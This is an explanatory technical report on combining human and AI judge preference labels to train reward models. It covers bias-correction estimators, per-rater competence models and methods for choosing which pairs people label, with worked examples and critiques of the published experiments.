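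The weights can also be tuned to reproduce a ranking of language models instead of to minimize the loss on preference pairs. The researchers used Arena's ranking, which is based on users' votes, and tuned the weights so that the reward model's average scores would match it. Over nine tests on held-out models, the median rank correlation was 0.83 without weighting, 0.88 with weights tuned for the ordinary loss and 0.95 with weights tuned for the ranking. No experiment trained a policy against the weighted reward models, so their effect on responses is unknown.

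The study's authors all belong to Arena or to an organization called Hiddenweights, and some also belong to UCLA, Stanford or Carnegie Mellon. Arena collected both the human votes and the test pairs for the mixed-label experiment. An independent test would show whether the method also works with other people's labels.

### Why fine-tuning can leave a bias in place

The same study includes a theorem about training on trusted labels last in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. In this report's terms, the correct number depends on one feature, such as accuracy, but not on a second, such as length. There are also many weak, irrelevant features, and there are more features in total than labels.

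The AI labels are correct for half of the examples. For the other half, they are too high by a small amount δ if the response is longer than average and too low by δ if it is shorter. A reward model trained on all these labels gives length a weight of about 0.4δ, and adding more AI labels does not reduce that weight.

Fine-tuning then fits a small trusted set perfectly. But because the model has so many features, it can fit the trusted examples partly by adjusting the irrelevant ones, and some of the weight on length survives. The theorem gives a minimum for the squared error that remains:

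remaining error ≥ (0.4δ)² × (λ / (λ + n′))²

Here n′ is the number of trusted examples and λ is the combined strength of the weak features. If the two are equal, at least a quarter of the error remains. If n′ is nine times λ, the minimum falls to 1 percent, so the theorem matters most when trusted labels are scarce.

The alternative is to use the trusted set to choose among the cheap labels. An ideal selector trains a separate model on every subset of a fixed size, smaller than half of the cheap data, and keeps the model with the lowest error on the trusted set. As the cheap data grows, the error of the chosen model falls to zero, even with only four trusted examples. Four examples are far too few to train the model directly, but they are enough to identify a good subset to train it on.

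The proof relies on the demanding assumptions that the trusted labels contain no errors and that half of the cheap labels are exactly right and just as varied as the rest. If a judge gives a length bonus on every pair, no clean subset exists. Finding the best 400 of 1,000 examples would also mean comparing more than 10²⁹⁰ subsets, and the researchers do not claim that their practical method finds the best one. The proof compares selection with fine-tuning on the trusted set alone until the model fits it perfectly, so it does not cover early stopping or replay. It supports the claim that a short final stage can leave a small bias behind, but it does not show that learned weights will always remove that bias.

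Large errors are easier to deal with. A companion theorem shows that if the cheap dataset is large, the ideal selector rejects every wrong label with high probability as the errors grow, even with a single trusted example. This is because one badly wrong label is enough to spoil a subset's result on the trusted set.

### Estimating each rater's competence

The methods above weight datasets or pairs, while an older approach weights the people or models that supply the labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) traces this approach to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which uses repeated labels of the same items to estimate how reliable each annotator is.

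Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add a competence parameter β for each rater to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

A rater with competence β = 1 follows the true scores, one with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with β = −1 reverses the preferences. If A scores 0.8 points higher than B, these raters choose A over B 69, 50 and 31 percent of the time, respectively. The algorithm estimates the scores and competences without a set of correct answers by alternately updating each from the current estimate of the other.

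An earlier model, Crowd-BT, instead assumes that each rater reverses a fixed share of labels. This is the random-flip formula from the section on label errors, with a separate error rate for each rater. FactorBT also allows for systematic bias. It assumes that a rater sometimes judges by quality and sometimes by an irrelevant feature, such as which item is on the left. A developer could include length as one of these features, but the model can correct only for biases that the developer lists.

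Shejole and colleagues compared these models on two human datasets. On 250,249 judgments of which face looked older, ordinary Bradley–Terry put 79.0 percent of pairs in the right order, and their own model 79.2 percent. The people who collected this dataset had already removed poor raters. On 11,763 judgments of reading difficulty, accuracy rose from 68.0 percent with ordinary Bradley–Terry to 69.6 percent with their model and 70.0 percent with Crowd-BT. The advantage became large only when the researchers added artificial spammers to the face dataset, making up as many as 44 percent of all raters. They did not test reward models built on language models.

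A mixed-label reward model could treat the AI judge as one more rater with its own competence parameter, β. However, this kind of model infers each rater's β from how well they agree with the overall pattern of labels. If one judge supplies 99 percent of the labels, it largely determines that pattern, and the model will estimate a low β for people who disagree with it. Several judges with the same bias cause the same problem. A team can prevent this by fixing β at 1 for its human raters and estimating the judge's β from pairs that both a human and the judge have labeled.

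*Who can we trust?* (2026), a study of panels of LLM judges, includes a method that similarly uses human judgments as an anchor. It adjusts the confidence of each judge's probabilities to match human judgments as closely as possible, separately for each quality the judge rates, so a judge can have more influence on the qualities it assesses well. Like β, the adjustment can make a judge's preferences weaker or stronger, but it can't reverse the judge's choice on one pair without changing its other choices.

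Estimating each rater's competence also requires enough labels from that rater. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), partly the work of researchers at a company that sells such rankings, starts from a prior assumption about raters so that a few labels don't lead to strong conclusions. This matters for human labels, which may come from hundreds of people who each label a few dozen pairs. With a single AI judge, the team can measure average reliability precisely and still not know which pairs the judge gets wrong.

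## Can human labels cancel the bias in AI labels?

Human labels can remove an AI judge's bias on average if people label a random sample of the pairs the judge labeled. The team measures the difference between the two sets of labels on that sample and subtracts it from the overall AI result. The human sample still limits the precision of the result. At the agreement rates common for open preferences, the AI labels may add less than a third to the value of the human labels.

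### Correcting a single number

Suppose a team wants to know how often people prefer system A's responses to system B's. An AI judge compares the systems on 10,000 pairs and picks A 70 percent of the time. For another 500 pairs, drawn at random from the same source, the team collects both AI and human labels. The judge picks A on 71 percent of these pairs and people pick A on 62 percent, so the judge overrates A by 9 points:

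corrected rate = 70% − (71% − 62%) = 61%

Pooling all the labels without a correction would give 69.6 percent.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this method for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions and few measurements. For a simple average, it is the same as a long-established method in survey statistics, the difference estimator. It makes no assumptions about how the predictions go wrong, and it also gives a confidence interval:

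standard error = √(variance of AI labels / 10,000 + variance of the AI–human difference / 500)

The precision depends mainly on how often the judge and people disagree about individual pairs. Suppose they disagree on 25 percent: only the judge picks A on 17 percent of pairs, and only people pick A on 8 percent, which gives the 9-point gap. The variance of the difference is then 0.25 − 0.09², or 0.242, and with 500 human labels the standard error is 2.2 points. Those 500 labels alone would give an equally precise estimate, so the 10,000 AI labels add no precision.

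If they disagree on only 10 percent of pairs, almost all the disagreements must favor A to produce the same gap. The standard error then falls to 1.4 points, a level that would otherwise take about 1,150 human labels to reach. A judge with a consistent bias and few other errors is therefore much easier to correct than an erratic one.

### Tuning the correction

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, λ, that reduces the influence of a poor judge:

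estimate = human rate + λ × (AI rate on the large set − AI rate on the doubly labeled set)

With λ = 1, this is 62% + (70% − 71%), or 61%, as before. With λ = 0, it is the human rate alone. The AI labels contribute evidence that the 500 pairs happened to favor A slightly more than the rest, so the human rate is probably a little high.

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains. The best λ depends on how closely the AI labels follow the human ones. It is 0.46 in the example with 25 percent disagreement and 0.81 in the one with 10 percent. A formula in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) gives the resulting gain:

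variance with tuning / variance of human labels alone = 1 − (share of pairs without human labels) × correlation²

The table shows how many human labels would give the same precision as each method.

| Equivalent number of human labels | 25% disagreement | 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | 500 | 500 |
| Plain correction, 10,000 AI labels | 470 | 1,150 |
| Tuned correction, 10,000 AI labels | 620 | 1,250 |
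| Tuned correction, unlimited AI labels | 630 | 1,350 |

Unlimited AI labels are hardly better than 10,000, because the human sample is now the main source of uncertainty.

The team has to estimate λ from its human labels, and the estimate can be poor when there are few of them. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that, for normally distributed data and a very large AI-labeled set, the tuned correction does better than human labels alone only if the correlation between human and AI labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. The threshold is 0.04 with 500 human labels and 0.24 with 20. Tuning is therefore safe in the example above but might not be if the team corrected each small subject area separately. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same human labels to choose λ and to calculate the estimate tends to make the confidence interval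 too narrow. Splitting the labels avoids this but raises the threshold.

### From a number to a training loss

The same subtraction works for a loss. The team trains the reward model on:

corrected loss = average loss on all AI labels − average of (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label) on the doubly labeled set

*Doubly Robust Self-Training* (2023) shows that the corrected loss differs little from ordinary mixing. Suppose a team has 100,000 AI-labeled pairs and people relabel 1,000 of them. Ordinary mixing replaces the AI labels on those 1,000 pairs and counts each replacement once. The corrected loss counts each replacement 100 times, because each relabeled pair also represents 99 pairs that nobody checked. *Semi-Supervised Learning via Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference for Wireless Systems* (2024) gives the tuned version, which multiplies the AI part of the loss by λ.

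Counting each replacement many times creates a problem for flexible models. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the correction is zero when the human and AI labels match. When the AI judge picked A and the person picked B, the correction adds A's score minus B's to the loss. Training then pushes this difference down, and unlike in ordinary training, the push doesn't weaken as the model comes to agree with the person.

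*DeDPO* expresses this as a change in the target probability. In the example with 100,000 pairs, the target for A on such a pair is 1 + 100 × (0 − 1), or −99, instead of the 0 an ordinary label would give. No probability can reach −99, so a reward model that can memorize individual pairs could keep lowering its loss by making those score differences more and more extreme. A smaller λ weakens this effect but doesn't remove it, so the team also needs to stop training early or limit the scores.

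### Why the human sample has to be random

The subtraction works only if the judge's average error on the pairs that people also labeled matches its average error on the rest. Suppose the judge overrates A by 25 points on the hardest fifth of the pairs and by 5 points on the others, or 9 points overall. If people label only the hard pairs, the team will subtract 25 points from the judge's 70 percent and estimate that people prefer A 45 percent of the time, when the correct figure is 61 percent.

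People can still label a larger share of the hard pairs if the team records the probability of choosing each pair. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs are hard, and the team randomly picks 250 hard pairs and 250 of the other 8,000. The probabilities are 1 in 8 and 1 in 32, so each hard pair picked counts 8 times and each easy pair 32 times. The weighted average error is 9 points again. This method fails if some pairs have no chance of being picked, so the team can't label only the pairs where the judge is least certain.

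The calculation is harder if earlier human answers affect which pair is chosen next. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assume that they do not, although some newer methods allow for this dependence.

As with the audit, the team must use human labels that the judge has not trained on, or the measured bias will shrink toward zero.

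### Tests on language models

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, published in February 2026, applies the correction to DPO. The resulting method is called debiased direct preference optimization, or DDPO. It also allows for human-labeled responses that come from a different model than the AI-labeled ones:

DDPO loss = average DPO loss on AI labels − average of w × (DPO loss with the AI label − DPO loss with the human label)

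The weight w is the probability of the two responses under the model that generated the responses in the AI-labeled set, divided by their probability under the model that generated those in the human-labeled set. Responses typical of the AI-labeled set therefore get more weight.

These weights can become extreme, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If one model makes every token 1 percent more probable than the other does, the ratio is about 20 for a 300-token response and about 390 for a pair of such responses. A few pairs could then dominate the correction. The weights also don't correct for differences between the prompts in the two sets.

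The researchers prove an upper bound on how far the trained policy's average reward falls short of the best possible policy's. Up to a constant factor, it is:

shortfall ≤ 1/(βε) × (√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × error in the weights w)

- N is the number of AI labels and n the number of human labels.
- v measures the complexity of the set of policies that training can choose from.
- ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree.
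- β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.
- ε is a lower limit on the probability of any response and on the weights.

More AI labels reduce only √(v/N), while √(vν/n) shrinks with more human labels or a better judge. The error in the weights disappears if the same model wrote the responses in both sets. The bound shows which factors affect the error but not how well DDPO will do in practice, because ε is extremely small for any long response. It also does not show that the correction beats using human labels alone. A disagreement rate of 25 percent makes √(vν/n) half of √(v/n), yet in the worked example above the plain correction gained nothing at that rate.

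To test DDPO, the researchers started with correct labels and reversed a random 40 percent of them to imitate a poor judge. They then restored the correct label on a random 20 percent of all pairs and compared DDPO with ordinary DPO trained on the same mixture and with DPO trained on all the correct labels. In a fourth test, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters acted as the judge, and one with 30 billion took the place of the human labelers.

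| Win rate | Ordinary DPO on the mixture | DDPO | DPO on all correct labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, small model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

The win rates are against the starting policy for movie reviews and against reference responses for the other tasks, where the policy sampled at low randomness. With more random sampling, DDPO did slightly better on summaries and dialogue than DPO trained on all the correct labels, so small differences in these tests may mean little.

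Random reversals are a poor test of a method for removing bias because they don't depend on any feature of the responses. The small judge's errors could depend on the content. With that judge's labels, DDPO closed only 60 percent of the gap, even though the judge agreed with the larger model on 62 percent of pairs, about the same rate as with random reversals. The two tests also used different responses and different evaluators, so the type of error may not explain the whole difference.

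The experiments relied little on human judgment. In the movie review test, GPT-4o mini supplied the "human" labels and a sentiment classifier scored the results. The main summary and dialogue tests used real human labels, but GPT-4o mini judged the policies.

The study also doesn't include a policy trained only on the 20 percent of pairs with restored labels. By the formula for random flips given earlier, 25 labels with a 40 percent error rate provide as much information as one correct label on a nearly even pair. The four uncorrected labels for each correct one would add only about 16 percent to the information in the correct labels. Much of DDPO's advantage over ordinary mixing may come from giving the correct labels more influence, and training on those labels alone would also do that.

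In the second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), the policy and the starting model answer new prompts during training, and the AI judge estimates how often the policy wins. DIPO subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labeled pairs from this estimate, weighting each pair by how likely the two models are to write its responses. It then updates the policy to raise the corrected win rate. DIPO does not rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. In theory, errors in the judge and in the weights matter less than in DDPO, because the bound on the policy's shortfall includes them only as a product.

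On movie reviews, DIPO won 87.4 percent of comparisons, compared with 79.9 percent without the correction. On summaries, the correction raised the win rate from 66.2 to 71.7 percent, but an uncorrected method that learned from a fixed dataset reached 73.1 percent. Giving the human labels extra weight raised DIPO's win rate to 77.6 percent, a gain as large as that from the correction. Language models supplied all the "human" labels in the DIPO experiments.

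### A test with real human labels

The image study *DeDPO* comes closer to what a team with a mixed-label set faces. It used real human labels and a real AI judge, and it compared the mixture with human labels alone. The judge, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, agreed with people on just over 80 percent of pairs. The study trained two image generators, SD1.5 and SDXL, on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets. People had labeled 1,250 of the pairs in each mixture. PickScore, an automatic predictor of people's preferences, scored the images.

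| Average PickScore | 1,250 human labels | Plus 3,750 AI labels, uncorrected | Plus 3,750 AI labels, corrected | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, FiFA dataset | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| SD1.5, FiFA dataset | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| SDXL, HPDv2 dataset | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |
| SD1.5, HPDv2 dataset | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |

The clearest success is SDXL on FiFA, where the corrected mixture did as well as four times as many human labels. The HPDv2 results are weak evidence either way, because 5,000 human labels were hardly better than 1,250.

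The researchers also tried CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, as the judge. It agreed with people on only about half of the pairs, so its labels should have been almost useless. As expected, the corrected mixture scored no better than human labels alone for SDXL on FiFA (both 22.57). But for SD1.5, it scored 21.90 with CLIP and 21.91 with the much better judge, so most of the gain over human labels alone can't have come from the accuracy of the AI labels. That gain may have come from the extra influence of the human labels, the additional images or chance.

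The correction did keep additional AI labels from harming the image generator. With about 1,200 human labels and SD1.5, ordinary DPO's score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI-labeled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. The corrected version stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. As in the worked example, adding only AI labels brought little further benefit.

### How much can a correction save?

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much AI labels can help a team estimate how often a model's outputs are good. The team has AI labels for many outputs and human labels for a random sample. No unbiased method of combining them can be more precise than using human labels alone on a sample 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large, where ρ is the correlation between human and AI labels. If the AI judge agrees with people no more often than the model's outputs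 are good, ρ² is at most one half, so the AI labels can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

The limit of two applies when verdicts are yes or no, the judge is right at least half the time, and the team estimates each model's result separately without assuming anything about how the judge errs. If the judge gives probabilities, the limit still holds for the tuned correction, but Dorner and colleagues did not prove it for every unbiased method. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can raise the limit to four. The worked example with 10 percent disagreement exceeds a factor of two because the judge agrees with people 90 percent of the time, while system A wins only 62 percent of the time.

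On real benchmarks, AI labels usually reduced the need for human labels by less than the limit allows. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 and human experts compared chatbot answers, they never halved the number of human labels needed. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, yes-or-no verdicts cut that number by more than half only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B.

High agreement between an AI judge and people does not guarantee that AI labels will reduce the number of human labels needed. If a model gives good answers 90 percent of the time and a judge approves a random 90 percent of all answers, the judge will agree with people on 82 percent of them. The judge has no average bias, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are good.

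The factor of two does not directly apply to training a reward model. The theorem compares the judge's accuracy with the score of the model it evaluates, but a preference pair used for training has no such score. If the team shuffles the order of the responses, each position wins half the time, so the theorem's condition would hold only for a judge that guesses.

The more general limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) is still useful, because Mani and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies to the gradients that training follows. At the start of training, when the reward model gives both responses an even chance, the human and AI gradients have a correlation of about 2a − 1, where a is the rate of agreement. This gives the following limits:

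| Judge agrees with people on | Human labels are worth at most |
|---|---|
| 68% of pairs | 1.15 times their number |
| 75% of pairs | 1.33 times their number |
| 85% of pairs | 1.96 times their number |
| 90% of pairs | 2.78 times their number |

The first row matches the Gemini judge and Arena's voters, so this kind of correction would add at most 15 percent to the value of those votes.

The benefit of AI labels also shrinks as the reward model learns. Once its predicted probabilities match how often people prefer each response, the remaining variation in human labels is random, and an AI judge that sees only the same pair cannot predict it. Real reward models do not match people this closely, so AI labels can keep helping, but they may not help as much as they do in evaluation.

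These limits apply only to methods that remove all bias without assuming anything about its form. They do not apply to weighted mixtures, which accept some bias in exchange for less noise. A team can also gain more by making assumptions about the judge's errors. If the team knows that the judge randomly reverses 40 percent of its labels, each additional AI label adds information. With the same judge, the general correction could raise the value of the human labels by only 4 percent, however many AI labels there were.

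*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to ratings of single responses as good or bad. A model estimates two error rates for each response: the chance that it would be rated bad if it were good, and the chance that it would be rated good if it were bad. The model uses these rates to infer the true ratings, then adjusts the rates until the inferred ratings match a small set of reliable ratings on similar responses. The reward model trains on a loss that compensates for the estimated errors. In the paper's experiments, CleanRM outperformed other methods for noisy labels and led to better policies.

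This method's guarantee holds only if the estimated error rates are correct and the two rates for each response add up to less than 1. A judge that approves every padded answer, good or bad, violates the second condition, because its ratings of those answers don't depend on their quality.

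## Which examples should people label?

Human labels are most useful on pairs where the AI label is probably wrong and a person can tell which response is better, but these pairs are hard to find. The largest reported gains over choosing pairs at random come from simulations in which researchers altered the "human" labels to agree with a reward model. Two tests from 2026, one with AI annotators and one with crowd workers, showed little or no advantage.

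Suppose an AI judge labels 100,000 pairs and gets 75 percent right, and the team can afford 6,000 human labels. If the team picks pairs at random, a quarter of the human labels will correct an error, and 76.5 percent of the dataset will be right. If every human label corrected an error, the figure would be 81 percent. Any further improvement has to come from the reward model, which may learn from the corrected pairs how to judge similar ones.

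### Rules for choosing pairs

Choosing examples at random requires no computation, and the labels represent the whole pool, so researchers can also use some of them to audit the judge.

Uncertainty sampling sends people the pairs for which the reward model predicts a preference probability near one half. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information a label gives about the score difference is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of preferring one response. This is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 when p is 0.9, so a label on the even pair gives almost three times as much information. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) builds a selection method on near-ties and proves a bound on how many labels it needs. But a probability near one half can mean either that people are evenly split or that the reward model has seen nothing similar, and more labels can fix only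 the second problem.

Another rule, called query-by-committee, has several judges or reward models assess each pair and sends people the ones on which they disagree.

A team can also look for pairs the AI probably mislabeled, such as those where a reward model's ranking differs from the AI label or those that resemble known mistakes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists other selection rules, such as choosing the examples expected to reduce the model's error most.

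Many of these methods work in rounds. In *ActiveDPO* (2025), the policy generates pairs of responses, a rule selects a batch, people label it, and the policy trains on the labels before generating the next pairs.

### RLTHF step by step

*RLTHF*, developed mostly at Microsoft, uses a reward model trained on the AI labels to find likely errors in them. This can work because the reward model learns the most common patterns in the labels, so a label that breaks those patterns stands out.

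1. An LLM judge labels every pair, using a short description of the task and the criteria.
2. A reward model trains on these labels.
3. The reward model scores both responses in each pair. The margin is the score of the response that the label favors minus the score of the other one. The method ranks all pairs by margin.
4. At the very bottom of the ranking, where the reward model strongly contradicts the AI label, the method reverses the label without asking anyone. People label the pairs just above.
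5. The next training set contains the human-labeled pairs, each repeated four times, and the AI-labeled pairs with higher margins. The method leaves out the doubtful AI-labeled pairs.
6. A new reward model trains on this set and ranks all the pairs again, including those left out. The cycle then repeats from step 4.

The shape of the ranked curve determines the cutoffs. For example, if the region of strong positive margins begins at 2, the method reverses labels with margins below −2, and people start labeling at −2 and work upward.

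The researchers ran this loop on a random quarter of each of two datasets: HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 training pairs, and TL;DR, which has 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4o supplied the AI labels, and each round used human labels for 4 percent of the quarter. The final reward model then relabeled the whole dataset.

| Accuracy on held-out pairs | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 78.8% |
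| Reward model after targeted labeling | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Reward model trained on the relabeled full dataset | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| Human labels, as a share of the full dataset | 6% | 7% |

Having people label the same number of randomly chosen examples barely helped. With 6 percent human labels, targeting raised accuracy 15.9 times as much per label as random selection did on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. This implies that random selection raised accuracy by about 0.9 points on HH-RLHF and by less than 2 points on TL;DR.

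People labeled a larger share of the data that the reward model trained on during the loop than of the full dataset. All the human labels went to one quarter of the dataset, where people labeled 24 percent of the pairs for HH-RLHF and 28 percent for TL;DR. The method repeated each human-labeled pair four times, so these pairs made up more than half of the training examples by the end.

### What produced the gains

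To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers repeated the experiment with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini. After five rounds, people had labeled 20 percent of the quarter.

| Accuracy after five rounds | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, without repeating them or dropping doubtful AI labels | 75.8% | 76.0% |
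| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Targeted human labels alone barely helped. The researchers attribute this to the wrong AI labels that stay in the training set, which outweigh the corrections and make the remaining errors harder to find.

This result complicates the comparison with random choice, because the random baseline mixed human labels into the AI labels without repeating the human ones or dropping the doubtful AI ones. The full method therefore differed from the baseline in both of these steps as well as in how it chose examples. A fairer test of the selection rule would repeat the randomly chosen human labels and drop the same kind of doubtful AI labels, but *RLTHF* does not report one.

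In the experiments, making four copies of each human-labeled pair worked better than making one or eight. Dropping many AI labels helped most in the early rounds, when more of them were wrong, while later rounds benefited from keeping more variety. Spreading the human labels over several rounds raised accuracy by up to 4.2 points compared with collecting them all at once, but very small batches brought no clear further benefit. Concentrating the labels on a half or a quarter of the dataset worked better than spreading them over all of it, although an eighth may have been too little data.

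The quality of the first AI labels made little difference once 10 percent of the labels came from people. Without human labels, reward models that started from GPT-4o mini's labels were 2.6 points behind those that started from GPT-4o's on HH-RLHF and 5.6 points behind on TL;DR. With 10 percent human labels, the gap shrank to 0.4 points on HH-RLHF and disappeared on TL;DR.

### The altered ground truth

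When the method called for a human label in these experiments, the researchers looked it up in an existing dataset instead of having a person label the pair. Before the experiments, they trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in TL;DR. They treated the resulting labels as correct in every experiment.

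The researchers did this because public preference datasets contain many mistakes, and those mistakes tend to have low margins, so the method would otherwise keep selecting them and carry them into later rounds. A policy trained on the altered labels also did better than one trained on the originals, according to an AI judge, so some of the reversals were probably real corrections.

But the changes make the task easier in a way that favors targeting. The new labels follow patterns that a reward model has already learned. They also remove much of the human inconsistency from the low-margin pairs that the method sends to people. Real annotators would probably make more mistakes on those pairs than on a random sample, so targeting would lose some of its advantage.

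The accuracy figures don't measure agreement with the original annotators either. If a quarter of the HH-RLHF test labels were reversed and the models' errors were unrelated to the reversals, a reward model that matched 89.6 percent of the altered labels would match only 70 percent of the original ones (0.896 × 0.75 + 0.104 × 0.25). GPT-4o's 74.7 percent would become 62 percent, so the method's gain would be about 7.5 points instead of 15.

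### Building a trusted reference set

*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses human labels mainly as a reference for checking and guiding AI labels. The first stage of its pipeline ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs, some verified by people and the rest labeled by language models. The human-verified set has three uses:

- **Validation.** A reward model trains on the AI-labeled pairs, and the researchers test it on the human-verified ones. For each human-verified pair that it gets wrong, they fetch up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool for AI labeling. If it gets the pair right, they fetch fewer as its confidence rises, for example four at a probability of 0.6 and one at 0.9.
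- **Examples for the judge.** When language models label the fetched pairs, their prompt includes up to eight similar pairs that people have verified. Several models label each pair, and the pipeline combines their answers.
- **Filtering.** The researchers train a separate reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. In the second stage, they use it to filter the much larger pool of public pairs that supplied most of the 26 million used for training. A pair passes if its existing label agrees with this reward model and also with either the best reward model from the first stage or the LLM judges.

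People who checked random samples agreed with 86 percent of the labels the filter kept and 92 percent of those it reversed. When the researchers filtered with two older public reward models instead, the figures were 71 and 60 percent.

Many pairs in the pool were extremely ambiguous, such as two responses that asked the same clarifying question in different words. The team therefore had annotators focus on objective, uncontroversial pairs rather than uncertain ones, and discarded pairs that an annotator could not decide. Language models, not people, labeled the pairs chosen in the search for the reward model's weak spots.

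Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total. Each label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

### How much the human labels added

Repeating the whole pipeline for each test would have taken too long, so the researchers tested its parts in the first round. They measured each change by the reward model's average benchmark score:

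- Curation by language models alone added 0.1 points, which could be due to chance.
- Human curation raised the score 2.3 points above that of the starting reward model.
- Adding retrieved human examples to the judge's prompt gained 0.9 points over AI labeling without them.

The pairs in this test came from a random sample of the pool, so the human labels helped even without a rule for finding AI errors.

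A longer experiment compared the first stage with and without human guidance. After eight rounds, the average score was 79.0 with it and 74.2 without it. The researchers then added the rejected pairs back with their labels reversed, which raised the scores to 83.0 and 74.5, respectively. This suggests that the human-verified set was essential for identifying which labels to reverse.

How people labeled also made a large difference. The researchers had the same annotators work under three sets of conditions, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0.

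| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | +0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task, the qualities to look for and how to judge them | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full guidelines | +3.2 |

Each condition used a different subset of pairs, and reward models trained on the three subsets already differed by up to 0.6 points before labeling. The gain from bare human labeling may therefore be due to chance, but the gain from the full protocol is too large to be. A team may get more from its budget by improving its guidelines and tools than by improving its selection rule.

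Part of that gain came from AI, since the tools included language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also measured how often other labeling methods matched its verified labels. People without AI tools matched 81 percent of the labels on objective pairs and 76 percent on subjective ones. Language models matched 75 and 63 percent alone, and 93 and 84 percent with human guidance and retrieved examples. This comparison favors the guided models, because the people who produced the verified labels had used similar tools.

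### Does uncertainty beat random choice?

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence for selecting examples by uncertainty. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2 and sent some of the test pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a slower but more accurate judge. Their measure of uncertainty rises as a pair becomes less like the training data. They chose this measure over how close a pair is to a tie because a better judge can help with unfamiliar pairs, but not much with pairs that people disagree about.

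They tested the method on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which contains subtle errors and misleading differences in style.

| Test | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, chosen by uncertainty | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The reward model alone scored 87.3 percent on RewardBench and 68.0 percent on RM-Bench, while DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 92.3 and 88.1 percent. Sending DeepSeek-R1 the most uncertain 43 percent of RewardBench pairs achieved 86 percent of the possible improvement, compared with 36 percent for random choice. On RM-Bench, most of the improvement came in mathematics and code, where DeepSeek-R1 was far better than the reward model.

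The researchers also trained a policy with the combined system. When they sent about 18 percent of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, the policy scored 29.8 on Arena-Hard if they chose those comparisons by uncertainty and 28.5 if they chose them at random. The policy scored 28.1 without DeepSeek-R1.

These results show that uncertainty can locate a reward model's errors, but they don't measure how much the model would learn from labels on the uncertain pairs, because DeepSeek-R1's judgments replaced the reward model's own and weren't used to train it. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest having people label such pairs and retraining on those labels, but they did not try either.

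In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters on actively selected pairs and found almost no benefit over random sampling. They used DPO, with new responses in each round and labels from several reward models and versions of GPT-5. Active selection did not consistently raise the policies' win rates, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. They suspect that fresh responses from the policy are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well.

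They tested only one selection rule. It first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implied reward. Because the rule did not target near-ties, the result is little evidence about whether people should label those. Selection did help in one case where training was unstable. When Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness with random pairs, some runs collapsed, and its average score on general benchmarks fell by about 10 to 12 points with two of the judges. With active selection, the score hardly changed.

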